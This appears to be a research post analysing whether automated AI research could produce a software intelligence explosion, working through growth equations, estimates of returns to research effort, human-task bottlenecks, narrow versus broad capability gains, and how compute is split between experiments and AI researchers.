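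The chip industry obtained the extra research by hiring more people and spending more money, which is slow. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Automated researchers are programs running on chips, so their number can grow whenever someone finds a way to run them with less computation. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. Whether that is fast enough to outrun diminishing returns depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

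### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the quality of the software, for example how much research a given set of chips can do, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers at work.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

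growth rate = E^λ / A^β.

More effort raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. With a constant staff and a β of 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If A measures how cheaply a model runs, a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

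growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. The usual way to write this condition is r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. (Some papers write φ for 1 − β. In that notation, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses, the condition is λ/(1 − φ) > 1.)

The next table shows the three possible outcomes. In each row β is 1.01 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months.

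| λ | r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 4.5, 5.6, 6.9, 8.6 | Progress slows down |
| 1.01 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | Progress accelerates |

In the first row, the software never stops improving, but each doubling takes 24 per cent longer than the one before. In the middle row, any small change in λ or β would make successive doublings either slow down or speed up.

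The step from A to E is uncertain because software can also improve by reducing the compute needed for training, so that the same chips produce a more capable model instead of more copies of an existing one. Chan and colleagues assume that the research value of such a model rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Tadepalli allows effort to rise as A^η, where η (eta) can differ from 1, which changes the condition to λη > β. With the values in the last row of the table, η has to be at least 0.72, so the acceleration would disappear if doubling software quality raised research effort by less than about 65 per cent.

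The equation also assumes that AI can do every research task, and partial automation makes the condition harder to meet.

### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly progress might speed up. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by

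2^0.39 ≈ 1.31,

and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed for training. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

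By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Extending the same sum to infinitely many doublings gives 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months, so the equation predicts a finite-time singularity less than two months after the pace has risen tenfold. The equation stops being believable before then. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. The ninth doubling alone would take about 16 days, much less than a large training run takes now. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time for each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

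The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work in parallel sometimes make the same discovery or try the same failed idea. Tadepalli builds this limit into his model, and Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work among the frictions that could slow the loop. λ could exceed 1, since researchers can specialise and build on each other's results, but that would be unusual.

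It may reflect how hard it is to measure λ and β separately. If research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, E^λ must grow at the same rate as A^β. Halving both exponents would fit the same history equally well, so the data can mostly be used to estimate only their ratio. That ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

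| λ | β | r | Improvement in software before the pace is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | about 370-fold | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | about 130,000-fold | 32 months |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | never happens | never |

In the second row, r is the same as in Chan and colleagues' example, but λ is in the usual range. Reaching the tenfold pace then takes almost twice as long and requires far more software improvement. In the third row, only λ differs from the example, and progress no longer accelerates. Anyone who corrects λ therefore has to decide whether to adjust β too, and the historical data give little guidance.

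The times in the table also depend on the starting pace. A first doubling in 4.5 months corresponds to more than sixfold improvement a year. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the first doubling would take 7.6 months, and the first two times in the table would become 29 and 54 months.

All these figures also assume that the loop begins at today's pace, so they could overstate how long progress would take. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, the growth rate under the third row's values would jump 25-fold, then decline because r is only 0.69. The first ten doublings would take about six months, compared with 45 months at today's pace. A one-off burst therefore doesn't require an r above 1. A sudden hundredfold increase is a generous assumption, since AI is taking over research gradually and the automated researchers would all have to share the same chips for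 their experiments.

### What the estimates of r show

When growth is steady, the equation provides a simple way to measure r:

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort.

Moore's law is an example. Between 1971 and 2014, the period Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research increased 18-fold, or about four doublings. So r was around 5, far above 1, even though ideas about chips became much harder to find.

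People did most of the research on chips, and the number of researchers grew much more slowly than the number of transistors. Chips didn't produce an explosion because doubling a chip's transistors doesn't double the research it does on chips. A high r leads to acceleration only when research effort rises along with the technology.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for AI software in three subfields. They measured research effort by the number of different people who had published papers in a field. Tadepalli instead compared the growth of research inputs with gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning reductions in the computing power needed for a fixed set of tasks.

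| Estimate | Central value of r | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, three fields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of AI software | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |
| Computer chips, from the figures above | about 5 | not estimated |

The central values for AI are all above 1, but three of the four ranges extend well below it. Tadepalli's model also requires a return above 1 on a second measure, which tracks how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people can do now. He estimates this second return at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

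Forethought's earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite it, along with Erdil and colleagues (2024), for the finding that better software does not by itself make software progress accelerate. The two findings are compatible. Progress slows whenever β is above zero if the number of researchers stays constant. But if AI does the research, the number of researchers grows with the software, and progress can accelerate as long as β is smaller than λ.

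Much of the disagreement about r comes from its numerator, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The denominator, the growth rate of research effort, is somewhat better known. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the number of chips about 3.3-fold. If total research effort triples every year, the efficiency estimates imply very different values of r.

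| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, from an earlier study | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

This calculation is rough, and it counts chips as part of the effort even though a software intelligence explosion would have to work without new ones. But it shows why nobody can yet say whether the true value is above or below 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, too, the outcome depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest progress produces a software intelligence explosion, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest do. Knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent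 of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

### Why the true value could be higher or lower

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. Suppose software in some field improves threefold a year while the number of authors doubles. The formula gives an r of about 1.6. But the field may also depend on work in neighbouring fields, such as chip-level programming. If total effort, including that work, tripled each year, the true r was 1.0. If it grew 1.5-fold, the true r was 2.7. Chan and colleagues note that the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on whether the number of uncounted researchers grew faster or more slowly than the number of counted ones.

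Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds. This makes r look too low, although a complete estimate would also have to count the people who did that work.

Estimates could also be too low because the equation treats research effort as a head count, so that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If that is wrong, a more capable model may be worth more than any number of copies of its predecessor, and research effort could rise faster than A.

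On the other hand, these estimates of r may be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Developers were adding computing power very quickly during the years the estimates cover, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on it.

The size of an AI workforce depends most directly on how much compute a model needs to run, but existing estimates of the returns to AI research use the compute needed to train a model. No one knows whether the returns are similar for both. Economists have tested equations of this type on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so applying them to software whose efficiency doubles every few weeks means extrapolating far beyond that evidence.

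### The case that returns diminish too fast

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop is too weak for an explosion and would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

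In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith summarises the argument in four points. AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in capability produces a smaller increase in the speed of research. Faster progress requires exponentially more of other resources, such as computing power and money. And AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

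The second and third points concern diminishing returns, and both could be true even if r is above 1. With Chan and colleagues' values, research effort has to rise by 65 per cent for every doubling of software quality to keep the pace of progress constant. Effort must therefore grow exponentially, as Naam says. But under full automation, each doubling of software quality also doubles research effort, which is more than the 65 per cent increase required, so progress accelerates.

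How steeply returns seem to diminish also depends on the chart's axes. Benchmark scores often rise by a similar number of points each time the software improves by the same factor. In the next table, r is 1.39, and a made-up score rises by 10 points whenever software quality doubles.

| Total research effort so far | Software quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 14 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 28 |
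| 8 | 18 | 42 |

The curve of score against effort flattens quickly: the first 14 points took one unit of effort and the last 14 took four. For the same research, the curve of software quality against effort bends upwards. A flattening score curve is therefore weak evidence about r until someone shows how the score relates to research ability.

An analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which Smith also describes, has the same problem. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This suggests that β is above zero, which makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but it doesn't show whether λ is larger than β.

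Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, and his chart of its strength draws on a model by Cunningham and colleagues. Their own rough calibration gives a shortfall of less than a factor of two, and they report that the loop has been getting stronger. The loop's measured strength depends on both the returns to research and the share of research that AI does. If AI does only part of the work, the loop can be weak now even though r is well above 1, and it will strengthen as that share grows. Projecting today's strength forward unchanged would therefore be too pessimistic, but extending the recent increase as a straight line would assume that the remaining tasks are as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

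In November, after Naam's essay, METR published an assessment that found faster progress at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. That weakens Naam's fourth point, the lack of acceleration, but it does not show that the loop could sustain itself without more chips.

Naam's argument about very large numbers of agents is stronger. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubts that running many agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains. This is an argument for a low λ, and the timetable above depends heavily on λ. His point about other resources also matters. The loop can supply its own researchers but not chips, so a high r based on researchers alone won't help if research needs exponentially more computing power.

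### How long r can stay above 1

Even if r is above 1 today, it can't stay there forever, because training a model or answering a question requires some minimum amount of computation. As software approaches that limit, β rises until it exceeds λ, and another doubling takes more and more effort and finally becomes impossible, however many researchers work on it.

Some parts of the software will reach their limits much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of chip-level code that already reaches 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed and so can improve by a factor of two at most. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further. AI research could therefore go through what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, accelerating while agents work through one type of improvement and slowing down again when it runs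 out.

How much further software can improve matters as much as r. Suppose r stays at 1.39 until software quality has improved by a certain factor, and then all progress stops. The table shows how long that improvement takes and, in brackets, how fast progress is just before it stops, compared with today.

| Room for improvement | Time at today's pace | Time with λ = 1.40 | Time with λ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
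| 10-fold | 15 months | 11 months (2.5 times) | 13 months (1.6 times) |
| 100-fold | 30 months | 16 months (6 times) | 21 months (2.5 times) |
| 1,000-fold | 45 months | 18 months (15 times) | 26 months (4 times) |
| 1,000,000-fold | 90 months | 19 months (220 times) | 33 months (15 times) |

If only a tenfold improvement is left, an r of 1.39 saves less than four months. Progress accelerates throughout, but hardly anyone would notice an explosion. If there is room for a 1,000-fold improvement, the last 100-fold improvement takes about six months instead of 30 with the higher λ, which fits the definition of years of progress in months. With the lower λ, it takes more than a year.

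A loop with a smaller r and a lot of room to improve can therefore go further than one with a larger r that soon runs into a limit. A λ in the usual range also makes an explosion less likely, even when r is unchanged, because the software has to improve much more before the pace becomes extreme and so is more likely to reach a ceiling first.

Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700. A 1,000-fold improvement would be only slightly more than the gain over those seven years. But past gains don't show how much improvement is still possible, and some of them were one-off.

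*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software, could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. That growth would come from better chips and more chip factories as well as better software. With a fixed stock of chips, only the software's share is available, and Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before the limits take hold.

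## Tasks AI cannot do, and gains that stay narrow

Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on whether r is above 1. Until then, people do part of the work at human speed, which can limit how much faster the whole gets. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster while people do the rest as before. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it goes about nine times faster. Infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.9 days, so the project can't go more than ten times faster while 10 per cent of the work stays at human speed.

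Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share h of the work stays at human pace and the rest goes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

| Share left to people | AI part 10 times faster | AI part 100 times faster | AI part 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The ceiling doubles each time AI halves the share of work left to humans, so a company whose human share falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent can work up to 10, 20 and then 40 times faster. If the share shrinks fast enough, human work never stops the acceleration, even though some of it always remains. How fast the share shrinks therefore matters more than its size on any given date.

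The arithmetic also holds only if every project needs the same mix of human and AI work, but a team with cheap AI labour could run twenty quick variants of an experiment instead of asking a senior researcher to work out the best one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, the mix is fixed and the ceilings in the table apply. As σ rises towards 1, the same human share holds research back less.

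### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model of AI research includes the shrinking human share. The model treats research as a large number of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work a unit of inference compute does on those tasks.

These definitions of efficiency and capability differ from everyday use. Tadepalli treats doing a task very well as equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost, so if a model starts writing better code at the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency. Capability rises only when AI can do a task it could not do before.

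Let α be the share of tasks AI can do, and let X be the amount of AI labour as a multiple of the human staff. People concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. Compared with what the staff would produce alone, the research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread thinly across them, people go back to helping with some of them, and output is 1 + X. The next table uses σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main value.

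| AI labour, as a multiple of the staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

Efficiency alone is not enough, because humans must still do some of the tasks. When AI can do only half the work, increasing AI labour from 10 times the staff to 1,000 times raises output from 4.3 to 5.8. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some activities become much more productive, the slow ones make up a growing share of total cost and eventually limit overall growth.

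Greater capability alone is not enough. If AI labour is fixed at 10 times the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they increase the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run.

A sustained acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the human share of tasks by μ (mu) per cent. With λ and β as in the growth equation, the two conditions are

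λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

Tadepalli rewrites them as returns that must both exceed 1:

r_E = λη/β for efficiency, and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) for capability.

In the long run the smaller return determines the outcome, so an r_C of 10 would not make up for an r_E of 0.9. Full automation isn't necessary, because the human share never reaches zero in this model.

### What recent progress implies

AI technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η and μ directly. But both returns equal ratios of growth rates that researchers can estimate. For efficiency, the calculation is

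r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

These are continuous growth rates. The 0.86 means that research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the 0.92 means that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Half the weight in the 0.92 comes from the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, and the other half from three estimates of training efficiency.

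Different choices of estimate or research inputs would put r_E above or below 1. The science-test estimate alone is 1.17, which gives an r_E of 1.36. But if research inputs include experiment compute as well as staff, they grew by about 1.15 a year, and r_E falls to 0.80.

Capability is harder to estimate, because there is no public list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI automates each, but has published only the totals. He therefore infers the human share from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In his model, AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. A longer horizon then automates more research, by an amount that depends on how much of the work consists of long tasks. The result is

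r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.47,

which Tadepalli gives as 3.45, presumably from unrounded inputs.

The 1.31 describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 per cent, of the remaining human work. The 1.93 is the growth rate of the horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023. Better software accounted for only 0.46 of that growth. The rest came from larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion couldn't rely on. Multiplying the three numbers together shows that software progress alone was halving the human share about every seven months.

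An r_C of 3.47 is well above 1, but two of the inputs behind it are weak. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of the whole economy. Estimates of how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer range from 0.52 to 1.87.

| Change to the inputs | r_C |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days, as in the longer trend since 2019 | 2.3 |
| Long tasks thin out slowly (0.52 instead of 1.31) | 1.4 |
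| Fixed mix of tasks (σ = 0) | 1.4 |
| Both of the last two changes | 0.54 |

The capability condition survives either pessimistic assumption but fails if both are true.

To see how often the conditions hold together, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Efficiency was the smaller return in 80 per cent of the draws. This suggests that hard-to-automate tasks are probably not the main obstacle, contrary to what the arithmetic of the human share might lead us to expect.

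As Tadepalli explains, the 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from a period when chips and staff were also growing. It is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result is near one half mostly because the estimate for efficiency is close to the threshold. The smaller of the two returns had a median of 0.99.

Even if both conditions hold, the acceleration may be too slow for anyone to notice. In the model's long run, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), where r is the smaller return. If r is 1.07, the growth rate rises by 5 per cent per doubling. Making progress ten times as fast would then take about 47 doublings, which is a more than 100-trillion-fold increase in cumulative research. Software would probably reach its physical limits first. The growth rate can rise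 more quickly earlier, while AI is still taking over large numbers of tasks.

### Is a longer task a harder task?

The most important assumption behind r_C is that the length of a task measures how difficult it is for AI. If that is wrong, rapidly growing time horizons are weak evidence of how fast the human share is shrinking.

The assumption rests on little data. The figure of 1.31 comes from the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the same curve held for research as a whole, an AI with a horizon of one working week could do about 96 per cent of the work. With the slowest thinning in Tadepalli's range, that share would be nearer 78 per cent.

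Both numbers seem too high given how agents perform on open-ended research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could work for six days, but they drew hasty conclusions from weak experiments. Deciding whether a result is convincing may take a good researcher an hour, so by this measure it is an easy task. METR's tasks contain little such work. METR rates them on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average score is 3.2. METR acknowledges that, unlike real work, its tasks have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context.

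Suppose such judgements make up 2 per cent of research and AI never learns to make them. The human share would then stop shrinking at 2 per cent, and the capability condition would eventually fail, however long the time horizon became. An explosion could still happen first, because research output could grow 50-fold before it reached the ceiling, even with a fixed mix of tasks.

The model could also be too pessimistic. In it, an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so Tadepalli leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The model doesn't cover full automation either. If AI took over the last human tasks, the capability condition would no longer matter, and the outcome would depend on the returns to research effort.

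### Automation in several fields at once

Tadepalli considers AI research by itself, but better software also speeds up other research, such as chip design, and better chips then speed up software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links between fields. In its model, research and automation in one field make research in others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research in every field.

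In a network, loops that would fade on their own can sustain one another. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the output of software research by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in hardware raises the output of hardware research by 0.6 per cent. Both numbers are below 1, so progress in each field would slow down if the other stood still. Now let each field also raise the other's research output by 0.3 per cent. The combined strength is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these four numbers:

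[1.4 + √(0.2² + 4 × 0.3²)] / 2 ≈ 1.02.

This is just above 1, so the two fields together accelerate.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other fields led to a finite-time singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite this as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

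The simulation is less helpful for deciding whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. It starts with software research fully automated, so people no longer slow down the field where the human share matters most. It also lets economic growth pay for more research, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to work with a fixed stock of chips. The finding about bottlenecks is more relevant, but like Tadepalli's, it depends on the speed of automation. Chan and colleagues say that we lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

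### Growth spurts

Parts of the software, as well as people, could be bottlenecks. AI may be much better at improving some parts than others, and the parts it can't improve would then limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues think this imbalance is very likely and expect it to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

A spurt can end even if the software is still far from its theoretical limits. Suppose training a model requires two processes and their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency A is given by

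1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

At first each process uses half the computing power, but AI can improve only the second.

| Improvement in the second process | Overall improvement | Overall gain from improving it by another 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |

The first tenfold improvement nearly doubles overall efficiency, and the next one adds less than a tenth. The first process limits the gains here in the same way that the human share of the work did earlier. The second process may still be improving rapidly, but further improvements to it add little to the AI that makes them. The loop can therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at first but not later.

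Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, as in making trained models run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing a new network architecture. So far, agents have done better at tuning an optimiser than at inventing a training method, which fits this expectation.

A stalled loop can start again if AI learns to improve the process that holds it back. Software progress might then come in spurts. This makes early evidence of acceleration hard to interpret, since the first few months of a spurt could look like the start of an explosion.

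### Acceleration that stays narrow

In a growth spurt, the loop itself slows down. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case in which the loop keeps accelerating but many of the abilities people care about don't. To build better AI, a system has to be good at AI research, but not necessarily at diagnosing patients, running a business or negotiating a treaty.

They therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output more generally. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software increases the flow of further software improvements by E per cent. Software accelerates when E is above 1. Let p be the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when software improves by 1 per cent. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

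E + (d log p / d log A) > 1.

The second term measures how p changes as software gets better. If E is 1.2, the second term has to stay above −0.2, so p must fall by less than about 13 per cent with each doubling of software quality. If p falls faster, growth in broad capabilities slows while growth in software speeds up.

One reason p might fall is that some tasks have too little good data. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so scaling up current methods might produce superhuman algorithm designers. The same methods might not produce superhuman managers if there is too little good data on management.

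The boundary won't be as sharp as in the model. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that a narrow acceleration would cover most work that is easy to check, including AI research and much of mathematics and programming. It could transform software and computational chemistry while progress stayed slow in fields that depend on messier evidence. Chan and colleagues say that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond.

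Narrow gains could also weaken the self-improvement loop. Some work in AI research, such as recognising a promising new approach, is hard to check. If gains on benchmarks don't improve that kind of judgement, AI could keep refining existing methods without producing the breakthroughs that later rounds of improvement need, and the acceleration would then be temporary.

### Would the gains spread?

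The main argument for expecting narrow gains to spread to other tasks is that AI research can improve learning itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep updating its weights while in use. Such a method would help most on tasks where feedback is scarce.

Suppose a model needs the results of 1,000 laboratory experiments to master a skill, each experiment takes a week, and the laboratory can run 20 at a time. Learning the skill takes 50 weeks. With a better algorithm that needs only 100 results, it takes five weeks, even though each experiment still takes a week.

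AI could also reduce the shortage of data directly. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments for reinforcement learning, and that AI systems could help design them. A system that turned a vague, hard-to-check skill into tasks with reliable checks would make that skill easy to check.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues, in an essay that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that much past progress may have come from better data. If so, gains in one field may not spill over to others, because a better algorithm might do little where good data remain scarce. Better filtering of existing text seems to give only a one-time boost. Post-training data may be easier to produce in large amounts, but someone still has to find out which answers are right, and that may be slow and expensive in fields such as biology.

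Spillovers between tasks may also fail to cause a lasting acceleration. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) simulates an economy in which data from one task help to automate others. When tasks complement each other, automation advances roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. If one step takes from year 1 to year 10, the next step of the same size takes until year 100. This is far slower than the steady halving of the human share in Tadepalli's estimates. Stronger spillovers give automation a one-time boost but don't change its long-run speed. An AI company that deliberately creates its own training tasks may do better than this simulated economy.

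The argument for spillover depends on AI finding a major new learning method, the kind of discovery narrow systems might be worst at. But researchers can measure how well a model learns from few examples by giving it 100 examples of an unfamiliar task and testing it on new ones. This makes few-example learning a more promising target for AI agents than research judgement, although Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method gives little sign of success yet.

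In Epoch AI's other test, models tried its employees' ordinary work. The results suggest that broad abilities still lag behind narrow ones, but the test compared them at only one point in time. To measure spillover, researchers would have to repeat the test with later models and see whether further gains on easily checked tasks also improve performance on ordinary work.

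## Computing power for experiments and for AI researchers

AI research requires computing power as well as labour, and the stock of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers, and notes that his model does not show whether a shortage of chips for training or experiments could prevent an explosion. His simulations, 49 per cent of which produced an explosion, therefore leave out this obstacle.

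### How companies divide their chips

An AI company has to divide its research chips among training the next model, running experiments, and running the AI systems that do research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These figures are approximate because they rest on documents for investors that included projections for the last quarter.

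The same pattern appears outside OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for its competitor Z.ai. Spending somewhat overstates how much calculation the experiments involve, because chips often stand idle between runs or while someone debugs a failed one.

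In 2024 AI researchers accounted for very little of these budgets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of research compute that went to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less, but OpenAI published neither the starting nor the final figure. It also cautions that such figures don't measure research progress on their own.

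Even after research is automated, running experiments may still take more computing power than running the AI researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which assumes rapid automation of research, projects that a leading company will use 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to run the AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. No company has published its actual split.

### How many AI researchers one company could run

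Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the amount of text a company's chips can produce. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, the workforce is

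10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that the models are as good as top human researchers, which today's models are not. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) used the same method and also estimated tens of millions of digital workers, but only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do.

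The calculation also assumes that expert-level models will cost no more to run than today's. If they cost 100 times as much, the workforce shrinks to 200,000. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and at that rate a hundredfold difference would disappear in less than two years. But part of the decline came from better hardware, which wouldn't be available if the stock of chips were fixed. The calculation also uses all the inference compute, leaving none for paying customers.

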